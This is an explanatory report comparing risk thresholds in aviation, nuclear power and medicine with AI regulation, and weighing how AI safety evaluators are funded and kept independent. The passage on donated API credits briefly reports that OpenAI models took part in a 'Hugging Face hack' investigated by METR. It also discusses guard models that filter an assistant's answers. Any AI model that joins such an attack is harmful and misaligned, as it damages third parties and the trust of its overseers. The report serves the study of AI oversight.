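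## How regulators set thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and AI

The AI Assurance Levels rank audits by depth but set no acceptable failure probability. Regulators of older technologies have used such limits for decades. Several of these limits are too low to verify by testing, so regulators accept other kinds of evidence in those cases.

| Field | Threshold | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
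| Aircraft systems | Each kind of catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours | Calculations for hardware, a controlled development process for software |
| US nuclear reactors | Core damage at most about once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor | Models that combine the failure rates of many parts |
| Industrial safety systems | At the strictest level, at most one failure in 10,000 occasions when the system has to act | Calculations for hardware, recommended methods for software |
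| New drugs | At most a one in 1,600 chance that an ineffective drug passes two trials | Randomized trials |

### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft failures by severity and gives each class a maximum probability per flight hour. For catastrophic failures, which usually destroy the plane, the limit is about one in a billion. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this number to the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. Adding up every possible catastrophic failure to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds and gave each an equal share:

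10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives a second derivation. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If none of 100 kinds of catastrophic failure is to occur in that time, each can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour. Fleets now fly far more than that. An aircraft type that flew 500 million hours, with 100 kinds of failure all at the limit, would have about 50 catastrophes. The FAA keeps the old limit because aircraft certified under it have had an acceptable safety record, but does not treat it as a target for the accident rate.

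To get approval, the manufacturer has to meet the numerical threshold and show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA can still reject a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure does happen. Engineers reach such low figures by combining the measured failure rates of parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The engineers then have to look for shared causes, such as a fire that would destroy both pumps.

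This method doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same faults. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical. It lets manufacturers rely instead on "development assurance", a controlled process for preventing and finding mistakes that is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm.

### Software levels in place of failure rates

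DO-178C, the usual process standard for aviation software, assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect of its failure. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) counts the objectives developers must meet at each level. The FAA's probability limits apply to the failure of the aircraft system, not to the software alone.

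| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths, usually loss of the plane | One in a billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | One in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Distress, possibly injuries | One in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Discomfort | One in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
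| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

The objectives include having a test for each requirement and being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. At Level A, testers also have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can satisfy this rule. Rushby points out two less obvious benefits. The rule forces engineers to write detailed requirements, because the tests have to come from them, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. DO-178C's predecessor did not record these purposes, so a company that proposed a substitute method could have lost the benefits without noticing.

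Rushby also notes that the allowed failure probability falls a hundredfold from Level C to Level B, while developers take on only seven more objectives, all about whether the code is correct. The standard contains no explanation of why this should make failures a hundred times rarer. Rushby's explanation is that more scrutiny raises the chance that a program has no faults at all, as discussed in the section on statistical theory.

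In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. They found it difficult to tell why the required evidence should support the conclusions. They also found that the whole argument depends on a separate safety process to produce the right requirements.

### What the higher levels cost and what they buy

Public cost figures are scarce. AFuzion, a company that works on such certifications, estimates from more than 20 drone projects that Level D software costs 15% more than Level E, Level C 35% more than D, Level B 10% more than C, and Level A 5% more than B. Level A therefore costs about 56% more than Level D, while its allowed failure probability is a million times lower. These estimates exclude the duplicate hardware that Level A systems usually need.

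Older industry figures for the previous version of the standard show a wider gap. Programmers produced 25 to 64 lines of code a day at Level D and 3 to 12 at Level A. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that comes to $13 to $32 a line at Level D and $67 to $267 at Level A. The verified seL4 kernel cost $362 a line, and its builders expected a second kernel to cost $127 a line. A full proof may therefore not cost much more than the strictest conventional process.

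The way a company organizes its work may affect effort more than the assurance level does. Umer compared two Level A projects and found that the one that worked in short cycles took 76% less effort per requirement than the one that followed the traditional sequence of stages. Because the comparison covers only two projects, differences between the teams or products could explain part of the gap.

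Even a fivefold to eightfold increase in cost is tiny next to the millionfold increase that testing would require. But manufacturers who pay for Level A do not get a measured failure rate. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) found no public evidence of the defect rate at any level. One study of military transport software found no significant difference between Levels A and B in the anomalies that automated code analysis detected. Daniels suggested having one team verify an existing open-source program to Level D and another take the same program to Level C and then up to A, counting the defects found and the effort spent at each step.

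Certified aircraft software has a very good safety record. Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that no passenger flight had suffered a hull loss, meaning damage beyond repair, that investigators blamed on software failure. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 do not clearly break this record, because the flight-control software did what its requirements specified. Those requirements allowed the software to push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, attribute all modern aircraft failures to such mistakes in deciding what a system should do, rather than in checking that the software does it. More objectives for checking code would therefore not have prevented these failures.

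### Nuclear reactors and industrial safety systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. The goals limit a neighbor's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit came to 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to about 2 in a million a year. Because these goals are hard to apply directly to a design, regulators use a simpler guideline that a reactor's core should be damaged at most about once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

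Engineers estimate this frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the probabilities along each path to an accident. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators all fail one time in a thousand, and the staff fail to restore power in time in one such case in ten. This path leads to core damage about once in 200,000 years, and engineers add up the frequencies of all such paths. Each kind of failure can be common enough to measure, but the product is right only if each probability is estimated given the earlier failures. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

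Power reactors worldwide have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores. At the US guideline rate of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number would be about two. Because there have been so few accidents, and most happened outside US regulation, the record can neither confirm nor refute that rate.

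A rule known as 95/95 covers a narrower question. If a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water, the metal around the fuel must stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204 degrees Celsius). Engineers have to show that it will, with 95% probability and 95% confidence. They can run a simulation repeatedly, varying the uncertain inputs at random each time. If n runs all stay below the limit, the zero-failure formula requires

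0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 59

The 5% failure probability applies only after a rare pipe break, and would be alarming for a reactor in normal operation. If such breaks happen once in 100,000 reactor-years, the overheating they cause happens at most once in two million reactor-years. The rule can require few runs because other evidence has already shown that these breaks are rare.

The rest of the analysis is the expensive part. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, reported in 2020 that its application for design approval had taken more than $500 million and two million hours of work. These figures include the engineering behind the application as well as the proof of safety, so they are an upper limit on the cost of assurance.

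Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown valves. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of allowed failure probabilities.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems that act often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
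| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, but for software they follow a list of methods, as in aviation, that gets stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. For a system that rarely acts, testing can come close to demonstrating the required failure rate. About 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the system is within the highest failure rate SIL 3 allows, and 30,000 would do the same for SIL 4. A control system that runs continuously would need hundreds of millions of hours of testing for SIL 4.

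### Drug trials and the meaning of 0.05

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally wanted two convincing trials before it approves a drug, each with a p-value below 0.05. This p is not a failure probability. It is the chance that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Half of that 5% covers results that make the drug look harmful, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and

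0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

or one chance in 1,600 of passing two. The share of approved drugs that don't work is a different number, because it also depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose that they test 1,000 drugs, that only 100 of these work, and that an ordinary trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

| Requirement | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
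|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary trials | 0.6 | 81 | 0.7% |
| One ordinary trial | 22.5 | 90 | 20% |
| One trial about twice as large, with a cutoff of one in 1,600 | 0.6 | 90 | 0.6% |

If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, only 2.7% of those approved after a single ordinary trial would be useless. In either case, doubling the number of patients makes a false approval 40 times less likely. As in the zero-failure formula, extra confidence requires relatively little extra testing.

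In 2018 Moore, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the median cost of 138 pivotal trials, the main trials behind an approval, was $19 million. Dropping the second trial would typically save about that much, plus any time the company would have spent waiting for it. US law has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, and in February 2026 two of the FDA's leaders announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this standard would become the default. Confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works in the body, should keep the useless share below the 20% in the table, but how far below depends on the quality of that evidence.

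These figures concern whether a drug works. Evidence about rare harms before approval is much weaker. An international guideline suggests testing drugs for long-term use on about 1,500 people. If none has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 500 on its rate. Regulators accept this weaker evidence partly because the drug may help sick patients and partly because doctors can report side effects after approval. The dosing assistant's target of one in a million is stricter than anything a drug company could show before selling a drug.

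### How strict a threshold should be

Aviation's number came from historical accident rates, which don't show whether it is strict enough. British regulators address that question by limiting the risk people should have to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this approach to a public inquiry into nuclear safety, which led to the official guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits. Below one in a million, regulators usually require no further reduction. Between these limits, a company must reduce the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

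To apply the rule, regulators have to put a price on safety. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so they will spend about $100 per person to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death. Suppose a chemical plant exposes 10,000 neighbors to a one in 100,000 risk of death each year, and a better valve would halve that risk. The valve would prevent one death every 20 years, a benefit worth $500,000 a year. If it cost $1 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The British rule could still require it, because inspectors have used cost-to-benefit factors of up to about ten for serious risks.

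The same arithmetic can set a threshold for the dosing assistant. Suppose it answers ten million questions a year, one dangerous answer in ten kills someone, and the developer could lower the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in ten million. That would prevent 0.9 deaths a year, worth $9 million. Confirming the lower rate at 95% confidence takes 30 million tests, which cost $300,000 with automated grading or $300 million with a pharmacist. The stricter threshold is easily worth the cost of automated grading, but grading by a pharmacist would take 33 years to pay off. For a service with a hundredth as many users, the gain would be only $90,000 a year, so even automated grading would take more than three years to pay off.

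Such calculations leave out feelings about who imposes a risk. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgment that deaths from autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths from human driving. They regard how much AI risk is tolerable as a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

### What reducing catastrophic AI risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the value of a statistical life to human extinction. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, once, at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each full year of GDP spent removes half of what is still removable. If G is total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

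0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−G)

Jones assumes that a life is worth $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP (more than $310 billion a year) in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far above current spending.

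The baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth. At Jones's figure of $85,000 in GDP per person, the spending comes to about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in units of one year's income, which makes the benefit look ten times too large. With consistent units, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero.

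Large spending is again justified if the initial risk is higher. With consistent units, Jones's formula gives spending of 15.8% of GDP for an initial risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Those risks are AI researchers' median answers to differently worded questions in a large survey. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, or at a lower risk if future generations count or if the first billion dollars does much more good than the model assumes. The latter is plausible because early safety measures are probably the cheapest. The answer depends heavily on how much risk a given amount of spending removes, and Jones has no data on this.

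Assurance reduces risk only when its results change a decision, for example by stopping a dangerous release or showing which safeguard needs repair.

### What AI rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define measurable tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the code sets no maximum probability and allows estimates in words such as "moderate".

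California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they set and assess their thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how unlikely harm of that severity must be. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an "unreasonable risk" of harm on a similar scale, also without specifying a probability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

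Britain's guide to tolerable risk does set a numerical limit for a similar level of harm. It treats the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is higher than one in 5,000 a year. A developer could not show that an AI model meets that limit from its operating record alone, because the zero-failure formula would require about 15,000 years of use without such an accident.

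Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards once a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The August 2025 version of xAI's framework is an exception because it also includes a failure rate, under which the company's models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. An evaluator could support that claim at 95% confidence with 59 refusals in a row, the same number as in the nuclear 95/95 rule. But the nuclear rule applies after a rare pipe break, whereas anyone can send a restricted request at any time and try again after a refusal.

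### The case for numerical AI thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is acceptable, which gives a reason for where to draw the line. A capability threshold is easier to test, but its level still has to be justified by a reason of that kind. They recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

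Suppose a regulator adopts Britain's limit of one in 5,000 a year for an AI-assisted attack that kills 50 people. If ten groups a year seriously attempt such an attack with a model's help, that help can add at most one in 50,000 to each group's chance of success. The developer then has to find the level of capability at which a model would add that much, but no benchmark measures success in a real attack. The number of groups is also uncertain. It might be one or 100, which would change the limit for each group to one in 5,000 or one in 500,000.

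Critics object that a numerical limit would make guesses look like measurements. A company under pressure to release a model could also choose assumptions that bring its estimate below the limit. This is a strong objection to using such a number as a legal pass mark today.

The first large risk assessment of US nuclear reactors appeared in 1975, and an official review in 1978 concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainties. But the assessment had also identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, well before they combined at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its totals were unreliable, but its comparison of different paths to an accident was useful. Murray and colleagues took a step toward this kind of assessment for AI in 2025, when they asked security experts to turn results on a hacking benchmark into probabilities of harm. Such estimates can help direct testing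 toward the assumptions that matter most, even though the total should not be trusted.

### Whether evidence about process transfers to AI

A regulator could follow aviation and ask AI developers for a level of rigor instead of a demonstrated failure rate. Aircraft engineers have begun testing how well this approach works for neural networks. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning system can meet the objectives of Level D, despite major conflicts between the standard and the way such systems are built. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts to meet Level C for a network that recognizes airport signs. Of the 23 objectives it analyzes, the developers met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network, and relied on the design of the surrounding system for the other five. The allowed failure probability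 at Level C is 10,000 times that at Level A.

Part of the difficulty, according to Rushby, is that a trained network has no explicit requirements or visible design to check. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers of such systems have to rely on random testing, red-teaming and similar methods, which give very low confidence. In 2024 they examined company and national AI safety frameworks and found that none mentioned basic safety engineering steps, such as searching systematically for hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them. Developers could take those steps without understanding how a network works inside.

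Aviation's success also depends on conditions outside its standards. Rushby lists thorough investigation of every accident, a small number of experienced companies, and new generations of aircraft that arrive only every 10 or 20 years. AI developers release models every few months. The FAA approves software only as part of a particular aircraft or engine, because the danger depends on how the software is used. A general-purpose AI model may be used in a toy or a hospital. Because nobody knows which of DO-178C's objectives make flying safe, a regulator who copied only some of them for AI could leave out the essential ones.

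The most transferable practice is to limit reliance on the component that engineers understand least. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI with simpler "guards" that can block its mistakes. Suppose the dosing assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, and a guard misses one in 10,000 of those answers. Together they would let through one dangerous answer in 100 million questions, yet each part's failure rate seems high enough to check by testing.

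To support the guard's miss rate at 95% confidence, evaluators would need to test it on 30,000 dangerous answers. The assistant would have to answer 300 million questions to produce that many, which is as many tests as the whole system would need without a guard. Evaluators could plant dangerous answers instead, but these might be easier to catch than real ones. The guard saves money if engineers can justify it in another way, as they can for a short program that compares a dose with a fixed limit. A guard that judges free-form medical advice would probably be another language model, with the same lack of evidence about how it works.

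## Who pays for assurance

When a regulator demands more evidence, somebody has to pay for it, and whoever pays often decides who gathers it. Evaluators who depend on a developer for money or access have a reason not to upset it. This casts doubt on their results, and more testing doesn't remove that doubt. The table lists the main arrangements in use or under discussion.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who chooses the evaluator | Main incentive for the evaluator |
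|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Developer | Developer | Keep the employer's product on schedule |
| Contract with an outside evaluator | Developer | Developer | Win the next contract |
| Donations and free API credits | Donors and developer | Developer, by granting access | Keep the access and the donors |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Government, usually with the developer's consent | Follow the government's priorities |
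| Pooled fund with assigned auditors | Developers as a group | An independent body | Stay on the list of approved auditors |
| Fee to a regulator | Developer | Nobody, since the regulator does the review | Meet the deadlines that come with the fee |
| Insurance | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | Avoid losses that the policy covers |

### What developers and donors pay for now

Developers' own staff produce most of the evidence, and they work for the managers who want to release the product. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest and broader expertise among the possible benefits of using outside assessors.

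Two of the best-known outside evaluators have opposite policies on payment. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from those companies, and excludes staff who have a financial interest from working on the evaluation. METR relies on donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier AI companies. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office and receives funding from Britain's AISI. METR has taken no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" that they provide.

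These tokens can be worth more than a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR the roughly $400,000 of API credits for investigating the Hugging Face hack. METR took no payment, but if its on-site labor was worth about $14,400, as estimated earlier, OpenAI supplied more than 95% of the resources used there. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a developer had also given METR the $600,000 of credits that a thief stole from it.

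Free credits let an evaluator's donations go further. But a developer that supplies them can also limit how many records the evaluator reads, without refusing access. In the Hugging Face case, the model that read the records belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warned that relying on OpenAI's models could weaken their findings (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). Having donors pay for the credits would not have solved this problem, and using another company's model would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

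OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the week of July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarizes the findings and describes the activity of about 1,200 agents in that week. An evaluator who takes no money can still reach a misleading conclusion if the company decides which week to examine.

### The dispute over evaluators' independence

Critics argue that refusing company money does not make an evaluator independent. In December 2025 several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which now has twelve members and has published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces many of the members to the same circle of donors, much of it connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. People also move between the evaluators, the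 donors' foundations and the AI companies.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in the AEF-1 standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and no rule in the standard can stop evaluators from worrying whether a developer will invite them back. Gyges compares METR with accountants, who would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

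Evaluators can have close ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

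*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that perhaps a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI for specialized nonprofits and government institutes, so a rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former employer in the industry would leave very few. But the shortage doesn't remove the conflicts of interest that such ties create. Some of the gaps are easy to close. Evaluators could bar their staff from discussing jobs with a company during an evaluation and for a year afterward, and could require large donors to declare their stakes. Evaluators' dependence on developers for future access is harder to remove, because only a law or a binding contract can take the decision to grant access away from the developer.

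### Public institutes

Taxpayers fund the largest specialized evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, compared with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for AISI's US counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation costs at least $10 million. At that minimum, AISI's whole budget would pay for about eight investigations a year, and the US allocation would pay for one.

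Public funding removes the need to please a client or a donor, but testers still need access to the models. The US center tests models under agreements with their developers, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A government can also pressure its own evaluators. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that staff at the US center, by then renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Gizmodo reports doubt about whether the center can still share its findings with the public. An administration that wants its country's companies to win the AI race may dislike bad news about their models as much as the companies do. The obvious remedy is to fund several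 evaluators from different sources, since a company, a foundation and a government are unlikely to want the same result every time.

### Why paying the auditor can distort the audit

When companies choose and pay their auditors, auditing can turn into "rubber stamping", according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the bias may be unconscious. A simple model shows when an auditor has a financial reason to be honest. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from this client in future years, and r the added chance of losing the client after a bad report. Let d be the chance that someone exposes a falsely favorable report, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. Honesty pays when

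d · L > r · V

Suppose that future work for the client would earn the auditor $1 million in profit and that an unfavorable report adds a 50% chance of losing it. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor $500,000 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, exposure must cost the auditor more than $10 million to outweigh that loss.

Reputation protects the reader least when a claim is about the rarest failures. If the dosing assistant answers ten million questions a year and fails ten times as often as its auditor certified, doctors may notice the extra cases within months. But suppose an auditor certifies that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack at most once in 5,000 years, and the true rate is once in 500 years. The chance of such an attack in the next ten years is about 2%, so a careless auditor could work for a long time with no visible errors.

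Bond ratings provide unusually direct evidence that who pays for an assessment affects its result. Until the 1970s, investors paid the rating agencies. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared these ratings in 2012. While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than those from Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated where S&P had the most incentive to raise ratings, among bonds that were expected to bring in high fees or had low credit quality.

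Investors stopped paying for ratings partly because once one investor had bought a rating, others could copy it and use it without paying. Safety evidence has the same problem. If one hospital paid for a thorough test of the dosing assistant and published the result, every other hospital would benefit, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The audited company is the easiest to charge because it always gains from a favorable report.

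Lawmakers can limit the conflict without changing who pays, as they did in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. After Enron's collapse, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling those clients many kinds of consulting. It also required independent directors, not managers, to hire the auditor, though the company still pays. A comparable rule for AI would have independent directors choose the evaluator. This would cost almost nothing, but directors also want the company to succeed.

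### The experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a change of payment system in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. A control group of 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things together:

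- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover honest measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a kind of air pollution. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors therefore passed 93 of every 100 factories, and at least 52 of those 93, more than half, were over the limit, even if every violation the auditors reported was real.

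Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which matters because even accurate audits would be a poor use of money if they changed nothing.

The experiment does not show which of the changes made auditors more honest. Fear of being caught by the repeat measurements might have been enough, whoever paid them. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than judging whether a model might deceive its developer. Gujarat had hundreds of factories to compare, but there are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI developers, so a randomized trial of their auditors could detect only a very large effect.

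The repeat measurements would be the easiest part to copy. Another team, paid by someone else, could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. For a $600,000 audit, this would add roughly $120,000 if costs scaled with the work. The reruns would catch selective or careless reporting, but not problems that both teams overlook.

### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists industry levies and funds run by a regulator among the alternatives, but recommends none of them because there is little evidence about which would work best. A levy of 0.1% on AI developers' revenue would raise $100 million a year if their combined annual revenue were $100 billion, enough to pay for ten investigations at METR's minimum price.

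The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a design similar to Gujarat's. In Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect a fee from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The plan uses private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

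The plan's weakness is that developers choose whether to join and pay the fee. Gujarat's factories had to be audited, but a developer that expected an embarrassing result could stay out of the clearinghouse. Congress could make participation mandatory, or government departments could refuse to buy models from developers that had not taken part. The clearinghouse also needs more than one qualified auditor to choose from. If only one organization can judge a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, the clearinghouse has to send that organization, which knows it can't be replaced.

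The levy has a precedent in financial regulation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect auditors, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, funded mostly by a levy that rises with a company's market value. The board supervises auditors but does not assign them, so such a levy funds oversight of auditors' conflict of interest without removing it.

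### Fees paid to a regulator

Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay the FDA a fee for each drug application. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. It cannot choose another reviewer, and it cannot sell the drug without the FDA's consent. These conditions give the FDA far more power over a company than an AI evaluator has over a developer.

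In return for the money, the FDA agreed to deadlines. For ordinary new drugs, the median time to approval fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Companies gained much more from faster reviews than they paid in fees, because a drug that earns $1 billion a year brings in more than $80 million for each month saved. AI developers are in a similar position. For a model that would earn $1 billion a year, a fee of $4.7 million would pay for itself if it shortened a review by two days.

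The deadlines also gave reviewers an incentive to hurry. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates terms with the industry. User fees now cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, so the agency can't easily walk away from those talks. An AI regulator could avoid some of this pressure by fixing its fees in law and letting reviewers extend a deadline when they find something worrying.

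### Insurers

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators. The developer pays for the evaluation through its premiums, and a safer developer could pay less.

An insurer has an incentive to prevent only the losses its policy covers. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion. A $10 million investigation would lead to repairs that halve the yearly chance of catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. This would save society $50 million a year on average but save the insurer only $500,000, so an insurer acting in its own interest would not pay for it. Insurers also set premiums from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

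The United States dealt with a similar gap for nuclear power. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $16 billion, and Congress decides what happens beyond that. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Similar shared liability might make AI developers more willing to report a competitor's dangerous shortcuts, although they might also agree to keep quiet.

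### California's law on independent verifiers

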